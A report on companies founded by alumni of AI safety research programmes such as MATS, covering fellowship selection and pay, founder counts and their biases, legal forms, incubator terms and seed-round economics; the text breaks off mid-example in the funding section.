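# AI safety companies founded out of research programmes: their record in evaluation, interpretability and verification

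## Research programmes, spinouts and the legal forms they take

AI safety is the field of research aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of unintended aims. Until about 2022, most people who worked on it full time were at universities, nonprofits or frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Since then, a growing number of people have left research programmes to found companies that sell safety work as a product or service. A research programme here means a fellowship, university laboratory or nonprofit research group where people learn and do AI safety research under experienced supervisors.

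The companies work mainly in four technical fields.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model two hundred requests for help with a cyberattack, each worded differently, and count how often it complies.

Interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model flatters a user, then suppress it and check whether the flattery stops.

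Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a machine checking each step of the proof. For a banking program, the specification might rule out any transfer that leaves an account below zero. The proof would cover every possible transfer, whereas ordinary testing covers only the transfers somebody tried.

Compute verification means checking by technical means where AI chips are or what they are running. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, an inspector would need to tell whether a data centre's chips were training a new model or answering users' questions, and might do so from the centre's power draw or network traffic.

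### How a research fellowship works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is the fellowship that comes up most often in the history of these companies. It is an American charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and 631 researchers have passed through it since late 2021. It pairs each fellow (formerly called a scholar) with a mentor from a frontier developer, a nonprofit or a university. The programme has seven tracks, ranging from machine-learning experiments to policy and biosecurity. Each track is divided into streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors in charge.

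According to MATS, selection for the winter 2027 cohort had three stages. Applicants first submitted written answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the experimental track then took tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. The remaining applicants chose and ranked streams, mentors ranked the applicants (often after interviews and work tests), and a matching procedure used both sets of rankings to decide offers. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

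MATS accepts few of its applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data on a site outside MATS's own domain, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, or roughly one offer for every eighteen applicants. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gave similar rates for an earlier round in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said MATS took 4 or 5 per cent of the people who sent in the first form, and about 7 per cent of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. The applicant pool has grown quickly, from 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the same unsigned analysis.

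An investor who treats a place at MATS as proof of talent is relying on a noisy signal, despite the low acceptance rate. In the unsigned analysis, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got an offer in three successive cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Application materials as a whole accounted for 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of that weakness is statistical, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people resemble one another more than the applicants did.

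The main MATS programme usually lasts twelve weeks at 40 hours a week. The winter 2027 cohort is due to run from 19 January to 10 April. The autumn 2026 cohort got ten weeks, and it was the first autumn cohort under what MATS describes as a move to three fellowships a year. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a MATS research manager tracks their progress and helps when a project stalls.

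The stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* differ on who picks the project. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying them out, and assignments follow in the second week. In a stream on scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend), the mentors set the direction. Some biosecurity mentors offer a shortlist, and others give the fellow wide latitude. So when a company grows out of a fellow's project, the idea may have come from the mentor. Whoever picks the project, fellows usually write a research plan midway through, and they present their results at a symposium at the end.

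MATS pays its fellows enough to live on. For winter 2027 it pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over the twelve weeks, and covers housing, travel, and weekday lunches and dinners. Fellows also get a budget for compute, meaning rented processing time for experiments. The MATS announcement of the cohort lists up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work and up to $16,000 for technical work, while the programme's home page gives a single figure of $24,000, which matches three months at the lower rate. The terms for the summer 2026 cohort were much less generous, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for the twelve weeks (MATS, 2026). Kidd stressed in the interview that fellows receive grants and that MATS does not employ them, so a fellow who finishes the programme has no job to resign from before starting something new.

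About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of six or twelve months. Applicants need their mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of their main-phase work, and MATS accepts about 80 per cent of them. The extension stipend for the winter 2027 cohort is $7,680 a month. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend in the programme, and expects them to work much more independently by then. A fellow with a company in mind can therefore have well over a year of paid research before needing an investor.

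For most of its history MATS aimed to train researchers rather than start companies, though by its own count about one in ten alumni has co-founded a safety start-up that is still active. In autumn 2026 it began to pursue company-building directly through a new track, described in MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*. Fellows on the track build and launch an organisation under mentors who have done so themselves. MATS reasons that the field has more promising ideas than people able to run organisations around them, and more money than those organisations can absorb. One mentor is Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses in AI safety. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, his fellows who want to found companies start by working out which threat they want to reduce and what might reduce it, and finish with a first strategy that they can use to recruit co-founders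 and raise money.

### Three origins of a company

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for scheming, grew out of the MATS fellowship. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, joined the winter 2022–23 cohort under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Apollo started in May 2023. "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," he says in a testimonial on the programme's website. Testimonials are weak evidence because programmes publish only favourable ones, but Hobbhahn gives a specific reason. He says founders have to know and trust each other, and at MATS the future founders could watch one another work for months without committing to anything. The work he published during the fellowship was on interpretability rather than the tests Apollo became known for, so the fellowship seems to have helped more in forming the team than in developing those tests.

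In university spinouts, the research tends to come before the company. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protection for AI models, grew out of a research team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, according to the company's announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). One of its products automates red-teaming, the practice of having people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Professors who found companies can keep their posts, and Kolter still heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. He also chairs the safety and security committee on the board of OpenAI, one of the developers that use Gray Swan's platform.

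A nonprofit research group can also become a company, either by splitting in two or by converting. Ought was a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason well, and its staff built Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023 Ought sold the intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of the staff moved there. A charity may not give its assets away to private owners. Ought (2023) reported that three board members with no interest in the new company decided on the sale, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and cut its own operations to a minimum. It may resume work if Elicit returns profits to its investors.

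Luthien, a much younger group, converted to a for-profit company in 2026. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme in San Francisco that admits only for-profit companies. Its founders also complained that grants arrive too slowly for the market they hope to influence. They had assigned their intellectual property to the new company when they set it up, so they had none to value or sell, and they agreed with each funder what to do about existing grants.

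These origins overlap. Apollo came out of a fellowship and began as a nonprofit, then announced its conversion to a for-profit in January 2026.

In this report, a "spinout" is a new organisation whose founders, central idea or first results came from a research programme. It is a for-profit company unless described as a nonprofit. Any one of the three links is enough, so the definition is broad. For example, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi attended MATS, worked as a contractor testing GPT-4 before its release, and then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated red-teaming system. PRISM Eval counts as a spinout because he trained at MATS, though he may have learned just as much from the contract work. Calling a company a spinout therefore doesn't indicate how much credit the programme deserves.

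A company does not count as founded out of a research programme just because it hires the programme's alumni. MATS lists the interpretability company Goodfire and the red-teaming company Haize Labs among the employers of its former fellows, but this does not show where either company originated. Some well-known companies in the same markets do not qualify, and this report discusses them only for comparison.

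### Legal forms and funding rounds

The legal form of an organisation determines who can put money into it and what they can get back. Under American law, which governs most of the cases above, the main differences are these:

| Legal form | Can donors deduct their gifts from tax? | Can it sell equity? | Can it distribute profit to owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Yes | No | No |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Yes, through the sponsor | No | No |
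| Ordinary company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefit corporation | No | Yes | Yes |

A charity, such as MATS, has no owners. It may earn more than it spends, but it must put the surplus back into its work. Hiring is also harder because it cannot offer staff equity. Kidd guessed in the interview that a junior engineer at a frontier developer might earn about $350,000 a year, against roughly $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at the nonprofit FAR.AI. He added that FAR.AI might have raised its pay since, and that some well-funded nonprofits pay much closer to what the developers do.

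A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that legally houses a project and receives donations for it. The arrangement suits a group that wants to start work before it has a legal entity, or before the tax authority has approved one. Approval can take a long time. When Luthien's founders announced the conversion, they were still waiting for the Internal Revenue Service to rule on whether gifts to the nonprofit were deductible. The project gives up some independence because the sponsor is legally responsible for how the project spends the money.

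A public benefit corporation (PBC) can sell shares to investors and pay them dividends, as an ordinary company can, but its charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' interests. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes the form as balancing the two. People dispute how far that duty binds directors in practice, and some founders add their own safeguards. Luthien's charter provides for an outside "mission guardian" to elect one director, but the founders have put off filling the seat and have set no deadline.

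A nonprofit can also own part of a PBC or control it. OpenAI is the largest example. Fortune (2025) reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's nonprofit would stay in control while the business arm became a PBC. By September, the nonprofit was also due to receive an equity stake worth more than $100 billion, according to its board chair, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*. Ought also has a stake in Elicit, though a much smaller one, and does not claim to control the company.

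Companies sell equity in rounds. The first substantial one, the seed round, usually pays for a small team to build a product and test demand for it. A larger Series A tends to follow once the company has customers, and pays for growth. Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding when it left Ought. Early sums can be far smaller. Sequent, a London start-up whose tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, raised $2.2 million, as reported by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*. Gray Swan raised $40 million in its Series A in May 2026, when it had more than 20 customers. It planned to spend the money on sales, its work with frontier developers and a bigger team.

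## How many organisations the programmes have produced

MATS's claim that about a tenth of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups is the nearest thing to a count of spinouts, but its wording varies between announcements. When recruiting in autumn 2025, MATS applied the figure only to alumni who had graduated before 2025 and counted only start-ups that were still active. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it left out both limits and wrote simply "around 10%" of alumni. But it kept both limits in a call for the same cohort sent to an academic mailing list, so the looser version is probably an abbreviation rather than a new finding.

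The 10 per cent figure leaves out recent alumni, which probably raises the share who are founders, because recent alumni have had little time to start anything. It also counts only active start-ups, which lowers the share, because fellows whose companies have closed are not counted. The figure is therefore likely to be too high as a rate for all alumni, and too low as a measure of how many older alumni have tried to start a company.

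The newest figure for founders dates from spring 2026, when MATS announced its autumn cohort. It reported 527 alumni, of whom 10 per cent had co-founded active start-ups, and more than 30 "initiatives" founded by alumni. In another call for that cohort, circulated in June, MATS (2026) again applied the 10 per cent figure to people who graduated before 2025. MATS has since changed its home page. An earlier version, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, gave figures of 527 researchers and 80 per cent of alumni working in the field. By September 2026 the page, now titled *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gave figures of 631 researchers and 75 per cent. Neither version gives a percentage for founders.

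The 10 per cent figure stayed the same from autumn 2025 to June 2026, while the total grew from about 450 to 527. MATS may have calculated the figure once for a fixed group of older alumni and repeated it since. Either way, it covers nobody who finished in 2025 or 2026.

### From founders to companies

The 10 per cent figure counts people, so three fellows who start one company together count as three. It also covers both businesses and charities, since MATS's examples of "startups" include Timaeus and Simplex, two nonprofits that do interpretability research. When raising money for the 2026 programmes, Kidd described the same 10 per cent as founders of "AI safety orgs or teams", and a team could be part of an organisation that somebody else founded. The term "initiatives" is even vaguer and might include a mentoring scheme or a conference series.

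Estimating the number of companies from the percentage takes some guesswork. MATS does not publish how many people graduated before 2025, but it had 446 alumni when Kidd made his appeal, 98 of them from the summer 2025 programme. If the winter programme before it was about as large, roughly 250 people had finished by the end of 2024, and 10 per cent of them is 25 founders. If each organisation has two MATS alumni among its founders, those 25 would have produced 12 or 13 organisations.

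The share of for-profits is harder to guess. MATS names seven examples in its two forum announcements: Apollo, Atla, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Five of the seven are companies, if Apollo counts as one after its conversion. But MATS chose those names to attract applicants, and the organisations it left out may be quite different. The table below uses five in seven as a high guess and one in two as a low one. Its second row applies the 10 per cent to all 527 alumni, a reading that the looser announcement allows.

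| Alumni counted | Founders at 10% | Organisations, two founders each | For-profits, if half are | For-profits, if five in seven are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 250, finished before 2025 | 25 | 12–13 | 6 | 9 |
| All 527 | 53 | 26 | 13 | 19 |

The first row fits MATS's usual wording of the claim, though it leaves out anything later alumni founded. The second row's 26 organisations come close to MATS's "30+ initiatives", which is mildly reassuring because initiatives are the broader category. The results depend most on the number of founders per organisation. If only one founder of each came from MATS, every figure for organisations and for-profits would double. Even then, the for-profits would number in the tens after more than four years and several hundred fellows.

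### What the founders say would have happened otherwise

A count of founders doesn't show how many of them needed the programme. In early to mid-2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Most of the questions were about jobs and publications. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control (research on making AI systems pursue the intended aims, and on limiting the damage if they don't), and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently.

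The survey had an open question about other "impactful outcomes", with "founding a new AI alignment organization" as an example. Sixteen people answered, but founders could skip the question, so the survey doesn't show what share of respondents had founded an organisation. Its job categories also seem to have suited founders badly. One alumnus who was working on safety start-ups at an incubator had ticked "AI capabilities", the category for people who make AI systems more powerful.

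Founders of four organisations described what MATS had changed:

- The reply about Apollo Research agreed with Hobbhahn's testimonial that it would not exist without MATS.
- The founder from Timaeus found the question "very hard to say". Something like its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.
- For Cadenza Labs, a new alignment organisation, the answer was that "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise".
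- PRISM Eval's founder said only that "possibly" no version would have happened, but credited MATS with speeding it up by more than six months and making it much better.

These answers are useful because nobody is better placed than the founders to know how they met or what they had planned to do instead. But three kinds of bias affect the answers, and all three probably make the programme look better than it is.

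Response bias may have skewed the survey's results, because alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. If 72 people were 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni and some 85 did not answer. About 56 of the respondents, or 78 per cent, worked on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of the other 85 did and 90 per cent if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. The respondents did include some critics. One called the experience "slightly negative" overall, and another complained that writing a proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken time away from research.

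Self-attribution means asking people to judge what caused their own success. A founder has to compare what happened with an imagined history in which the organisation might not exist. The answers also share phrases, which suggests that respondents picked from a list. One respondent who had organised two conferences chose both "less than six months" and "more than six months" for how much sooner they had happened.

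The founders of Apollo and Timaeus also have close ties to the people who run and teach the programme. Evan Hubinger mentored both Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus at MATS. He was later among the people who directed early grants to both organisations, according to *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal by Manifund, which gives individuals budgets for AI safety grants. Kidd also helped to fund Timaeus, and Hobbhahn now mentors at MATS. These ties make it more believable that the programme mattered, since it seems to have led the founders to backers as well as colleagues, but they also make the founders less independent as sources on its effect.

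Survivorship bias arises when a count includes only the organisations that lasted. Suppose 40 of the 250 older alumni had founded something and 15 of them had since closed it. MATS would still report 10 per cent, and a prospective founder could not know that more than a third of the founders had failed. The survey has a milder form of the same problem, because someone whose organisation has closed has little to enter under "impactful outcomes".

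A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents but did little to fix this. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's data, the survey was opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and its results are an upper bound on the programme's impact. The analysis doesn't give the number of founders. Of the respondents, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Connections and references are also useful for finding a co-founder or an investor, though most of these respondents had probably used them to look for a job.

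### The organisations that can be named

The table below lists organisations whose founders or leaders attended MATS or the Pivotal Research Fellowship, a nine-week programme in London. Some are more clearly products of a programme than others. MATS calls Leap Laboratories "a spin out of MATS", whereas Athena is included only because its founder took part in two MATS programmes. A dash marks a detail that neither the fellowships nor Manifund gives.

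| Organisation | Founder or head named | Fellowship | Started | Work | Legal form | Money raised | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | MATS | 2023 | Tests for scheming | Nonprofit, converting to a for-profit from 2026 | About $2.3m in early grants; seed round of about $20m (Manifund's estimate) | Active, around 40 people |
| Athena | A former fellow | MATS | — | Mentoring for women in AI safety research | — | — | — |
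| Atla | — | MATS | — | Evaluation | Company | — | Active in autumn 2025 |
| Cadenza Labs | — | MATS | By 2024 | Alignment research | — | — | — |
| Catalyze Impact | — | Pivotal | — | Incubator for AI safety organisations | — | — | — |
| Center for AI Policy | Thomas Larsen | MATS | — | Policy advocacy | — | — | Founder and a later head have left |
| Leap Laboratories | — | MATS | — | Interpretability | Company | — | Active in autumn 2025 |
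| PRISM Eval | Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | MATS, Pivotal | By 2024 | Automated red-teaming | — | — | Co-founder is starting another company |
| Simplex | — | MATS | — | Interpretability | Nonprofit | — | — |
| Theorem | — | MATS | 2025 | Formal verification | Company | Venture capital, sum unknown | Active in autumn 2025 |
| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland | MATS | 2023 | Interpretability | Nonprofit | $143,000 to start; $160m grant after merger | Merged with Resolution |
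| WeaveMind | Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | MATS | — | — | For-profit | — | In Seldon Lab's second batch |
| Workshop Labs | — | MATS | — | Outside the four technical fields | Company | — | Active in autumn 2025 |

The gaps come partly from how the fellowships publicise their alumni. Two MATS announcements mention Workshop Labs without describing its product, founders or finances. It still adds to the founder count, though it works outside the four technical fields. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, is also outside those fields.

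Neither fellowship reports any closures or acquisitions, which is unsurprising in material written to recruit applicants. Staff profiles show a few departures. Larsen has moved from the Center for AI Policy to the AI Futures Project. One of the center's later heads and the former chief science officer of Leap Laboratories are now research managers at MATS. People also leave healthy organisations, so these moves don't show that any organisation has closed.

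PRISM Eval is similarly hard to count. Feuillade-Montixi presented its red-teaming system at an AI summit in Paris, and by September 2026 he was founding WeaveMind at Seldon Lab, the start-up programme that Luthien joined. He doesn't mention what became of PRISM Eval. He is one founder either way, but a count of organisations could include one company or two.

A count of organisations also hides large differences in their funding. Timaeus began with $143,000 in grants through Manifund. After it merged with Resolution, it received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, in what Manifund describes as that funder's largest AI safety grant. That is eight times Manifund's estimate for Apollo's seed round. The largest known sum in the table is a charitable grant, so the MATS record gives little support to the idea that a safety group must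 become a business to raise large sums.

### Comparing programmes and cohorts

Few other fellowships publish founder figures. Pivotal Research reports that "a handful" of its 129 alumni across seven cohorts have founded organisations, and names three: PRISM Eval, Catalyze Impact and Moirai. MATS's figure of 10 per cent counts people, while Pivotal names organisations, so comparing it with three out of 129 would exaggerate the difference. If each organisation has two founders, MATS has produced one organisation for every 20 alumni, against one for every 43 at Pivotal. The gap would be smaller still if "a handful" means more than three.

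Adding the programmes' totals would count some organisations twice. Both MATS and Pivotal list PRISM Eval, for example, so a funder comparing the two programmes by their spinouts would credit both with the same company.

Fellowships also produce some organisations indirectly. Catalyze Impact helps others start AI safety organisations, including Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe over days or weeks of running, and Wiser Human, a London group whose founders come from risk management and software engineering. An incubator is not a research programme, so these groups do not count as spinouts unless their founders also trained at a research programme. Wiser Human would be hard to classify in any case, because Catalyze described its structure as "most likely non-profit, exploring for-profit opportunities".

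Many companies in these markets may have started without help from a fellowship. Kidd's 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders* gives six examples of venture-backed AI security start-ups launched that year: AISLE, Theorem, Virtue AI, Lucid Computing, TamperSec and Ulyssean. Only Theorem is also among MATS's examples of start-ups founded by its alumni. MATS's lists are incomplete, so alumni may have helped found the others, but Kidd was arguing for more support for founders and had good reason to mention any such link.

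The 10 per cent figure is also an unreliable guide to current fellows, because the alumni behind it came through a very different selection process. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put the programme's acceptance rate at 33 per cent in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. One commenter argued that the typical participant had got steadily worse, and that by the end of a programme half the participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes thought that quality had dipped slightly, though the fourth had also had more very weak participants. Another commenter suggested that early cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that MATS had since used up most of that supply.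 If long-standing concern about AI leads people to found safety organisations, the share of fellows who become founders could fall even as fellows become better researchers.

The new founding track may instead raise MATS's founder rate. One of its streams is for building AI assurance companies, under mentors who have sold companies of their own. In another, run by the investor and grantmaker Halcyon, fellows arrive with rough ideas and Halcyon expects them to start building. These fellows will count towards MATS's alumni total. Unless MATS reports them separately, a higher founder rate in later years could simply mean that it had begun to admit people who already planned to start an organisation.

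## How a research project becomes a funded company

A research project usually acquires six things on the way to becoming a funded company, though not always in this order: a result or tool, a co-founder, a first user, a place in an incubator, a legal form and a first investment. Luthien, which converted to a for-profit in 2026, raised its first grants with one founder and no finished product, and went through two incubators about a year apart.

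### A tool, a partner and a user

Founders need a result or tool that other people might want, but it doesn't have to come from their own fellowship project. Jai Dhyani, a former machine-learning engineer at Meta and Amazon, worked at MATS with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He co-wrote RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The company he started, Luthien, instead develops ideas from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, into software that limits the harm an AI system can do if its model misbehaves.

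A project can stop at this point because the fellow takes a job. Seldon Labs, which runs the Seldon Lab programme, lists this among the most likely ways its own work could fail, because the best founders might join frontier developers instead. In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months that could keep some such projects going. One of its three tracks is for researchers who want to start an organisation or a new line of research. Teams can apply together if at least one member has relevant research experience. The residency will start in early 2027 and take at most 30 people a year across all three tracks.

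The search for a co-founder can also end a project or merge it with another. In the winter 2024–25 cohort of the London incubator Catalyze Impact, at least seven of the eleven organisations named only one founder. Two of those founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, had attended MATS and wanted to automate safety research. Mehta expected to run a nonprofit, while Thibodeau had chosen a public benefit corporation. They founded a single nonprofit together, Coordinal Research. Mehta told Catalyze Impact that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the programme.

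Incubators differ on whether strangers make good co-founders. Entrepreneurs First recruits individuals and expects them to find partners within the cohort. In *Entrepreneur First London* (2019), a participant recalls the organisers telling the room at the start that most of them would not reach the end. BlueDot Impact tried a much shorter version in autumn 2025, bringing seven people to its London office for five days in the hope of finding at least one pair of co-founders. According to *A BlueDot incubator v1*, the organisers were still not sure a week later whether they had found one. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* now asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague, and advises people without a partner to think back over past collaborators.

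*Hacking away at p(doom)* describes a one-day hackathon that Prince and Josh, two interns at Entrepreneurs First, ran with BlueDot to find founders. More than 160 people registered and about 30 got places. A dozen teams spent 12 hours on projects that had to help with AI safety and have a chance of attracting venture capital.

A first user shows the founders whether anyone will put up with the tool's drawbacks. In a funding application, Dhyani wrote that Luthien might fail because its software didn't help enough to justify the extra expense, delay and complexity. He planned to start with coding assistants that occasionally misbehave, where the stakes are low. He also worried that everyday uses might differ so much from dangerous ones that the lessons wouldn't apply. If so, a company could find paying customers and still learn little about preventing a catastrophe.

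### What the incubators offer

Incubators help with several of these steps, but their terms vary widely. Some invest through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a contract under which an investor pays now and gets shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. Clifford (2024) offered such terms in *Introducing def/acc at EF* to founders of "def/acc" companies, which build defensive technology. Seldon Lab invests up to $500,000 in each start-up, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, a listing with AI-generated text. Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, charges nothing for its 5050 programme, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists the programme as taking no equity.

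| Programme | Terms | Size | Output, by the organisers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Stipend on request; introductions to donors and investors | 11 organisations, winter 2024–25 | Three raised about $315,000 between them |
| Seldon Lab | Three months; investment of up to $500,000 | 6 teams in the second batch | First batch raised more than $10m |
| Entrepreneurs First, def/acc | 12 weeks' stipend; then $125,000 for 8% and a $125,000 SAFE | One small cohort | No total for the cohort |
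| Halcyon Futures | Grants or investments, set case by case | About 20 organisations in all | More than $300m raised |
| Fifty Years, 5050 | 14 to 16 weeks of free training; no equity | 50 people in the first cohort | 15 companies, all of which raised money |
| BlueDot, incubator week | Five days; grants of up to $200,000 | 50 people in all | More than $10m raised |

Y Combinator, the best-known start-up accelerator, mostly takes companies that already exist and invests a standard $500,000 in each, according to Sacra's *Productizing founder formation at Entrepreneur First*. Kidd notes that it has backed several AI security and interpretability start-ups.

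Most of the output figures measure money raised, which is easier to count than research done or risk reduced. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, Catalyze set a target in advance that at least 30 per cent of the organisations, or four of a cohort of eleven, would each raise more than $1m within a year. The three that Catalyze later picked out as promising were far short of that amount when it reported on them. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000, although Luthien had asked for $500,000 and Wiser Human for $400,000. Catalyze reported within months of the programme's end, so some of the eleven may have reached $1m later.

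Participants in Catalyze's programme estimated that it had brought their plans forward by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66 per cent said their time there had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85 per cent said so after the in-person phase. Part of that increase may reflect who stayed for the second phase. The programme also put founders in touch with donors, but Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes rounds of only three to six proposals, with grants of roughly $50,000 to $300,000 for nonprofits. If all eleven organisations had wanted a place in the same round, at least five would have missed out.

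Seldon's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, and Seldon reports that its companies won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When a commenter on its funding appeal asked what difference the programme had made, co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6 per cent of the $10m total. He also credited it with Workshop Labs' successful round, with helping companies become public benefit corporations and with blocking a "predatory investor". He conceded that Seldon had less effect on the companies' strategy, because their founders had strong opinions. This limited influence matters because Seldon lists companies drifting away from safety-critical problems as one way it could fail.

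Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and venture capital firm, has the largest total. Its founder, Mike McCormick, claims more than 20 new organisations in two years and over $300m in follow-on funding, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists 20 organisations and over $350m, or about $17.5m each on average. Neither source breaks the total down, so one or two very large rounds could account for most of it. Halcyon also chooses people who have already made some progress. For its MATS stream, it wants people with strong technical skills, experience of working on a usable product and openness to failure, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

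The 5050 programme has the clearest record of producing companies, though most of that record has little to do with AI safety. Fifty Years' *5050 Applications are Open* reports that the first cohort of 50 scientists and engineers produced 15 companies. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* reports that two British cohorts with 86 participants produced 26 companies, which had raised more than £7.75m. Both results amount to about 30 companies per 100 participants, in fields from robotics to immunology. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes a newer track for AI but gives no separate results for it.

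BlueDot Impact's first incubator week produced one funded start-up, Exona, which prices the risks of AI models. BlueDot's *Announcing incubator week v2* reports that Exona received a £50,000 grant and then raised more money elsewhere. By spring 2026 BlueDot was paying in stages. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists $5,000 on the spot for a strong pitch and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress. This would limit BlueDot's loss to $5,000 if a project made no progress after the pitch.

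These totals overlap, as the fellowships' totals do. TamperSec, which makes tamper-detecting hardware for AI chips, received support from both Catalyze and Entrepreneurs First's def/acc programme. Luthien went through Catalyze and Seldon.

### Luthien's move to a for-profit

An incubator's rules can determine a project's legal form. Seldon does not accept nonprofits, and that decided Luthien's legal form. Catalyze let founders choose, and three of its eleven organisations were companies, while at least six were nonprofits or leaned that way. BlueDot also accepts both, but thinks a nonprofit is often the better fit and that business incentives line up with impact only "in rare cases".

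Luthien started out funded by donations. Dhyani reported raising about $200,000 in a year, including $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The rest came from individuals, who mostly gave $5,000 to $20,000 each. This was enough to fund his own work for more than a year, but not the team of engineers he wanted to hire in Seattle. Scott Wofford later joined him as co-founder.

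In January 2026 Luthien's founders joined Seldon's second batch in San Francisco. Seldon's maximum investment in a start-up was two and a half times what Dhyani had reported raising in grants and donations, but Luthien doesn't disclose how much it received. Besides the slow grants, the founders cited the rapid spread of coding agents, which they saw as a reason to release products quickly. They were due to pitch to investors at Seldon Lab's demo day on 16 April.

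Converting into a company was unusually easy for Luthien because it had no intellectual property to sell and had not yet received a ruling on its tax status. It would be much harder for an older charity with staff, assets and years of donations, as Ought's sale to Elicit showed.

### What the first investment costs

Several investors now specialise in AI safety. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston describes the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), which he founded after serving as president of Y Combinator. SAIF backs only for-profit companies, including Lucid Computing, which proves where AI computation takes place; the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which protects small businesses from attacks. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for some of the gravest dangers,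 including misaligned systems that threaten human survival.

Juniper Ventures says it invests in companies working to make AI safe, secure and beneficial, a description that would fit many ordinary software firms. Its activities show its interest in safety founders more clearly. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists it among the mentors on the founding track, and Nick Fitz of Juniper advises Seldon. SAIF and Seldon have both backed Lucid Computing, and Ralston was the keynote guest at Seldon's demo day. Because this circle is so small, support from a second investor may be weaker evidence about a company than it would be elsewhere.

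This invented seed round shows how much of their company founders give up. Two former fellows start a company and own half each. An accelerator invests on the def/acc terms, which are $125,000 for 8 per cent and another $125,000 through a SAFE. A specialist fund adds $100,000 through a SAFE with a $10m cap, the terms that the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists for SAIF. The cap is the highest company valuation at which the money converts into shares, so $100,000 buys at least 1 per cent before the next round. The accelerator's SAFE has a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets the accelerator adopt the better terms of a later SAFE, so it gets the same cap and another 1.25 per cent.

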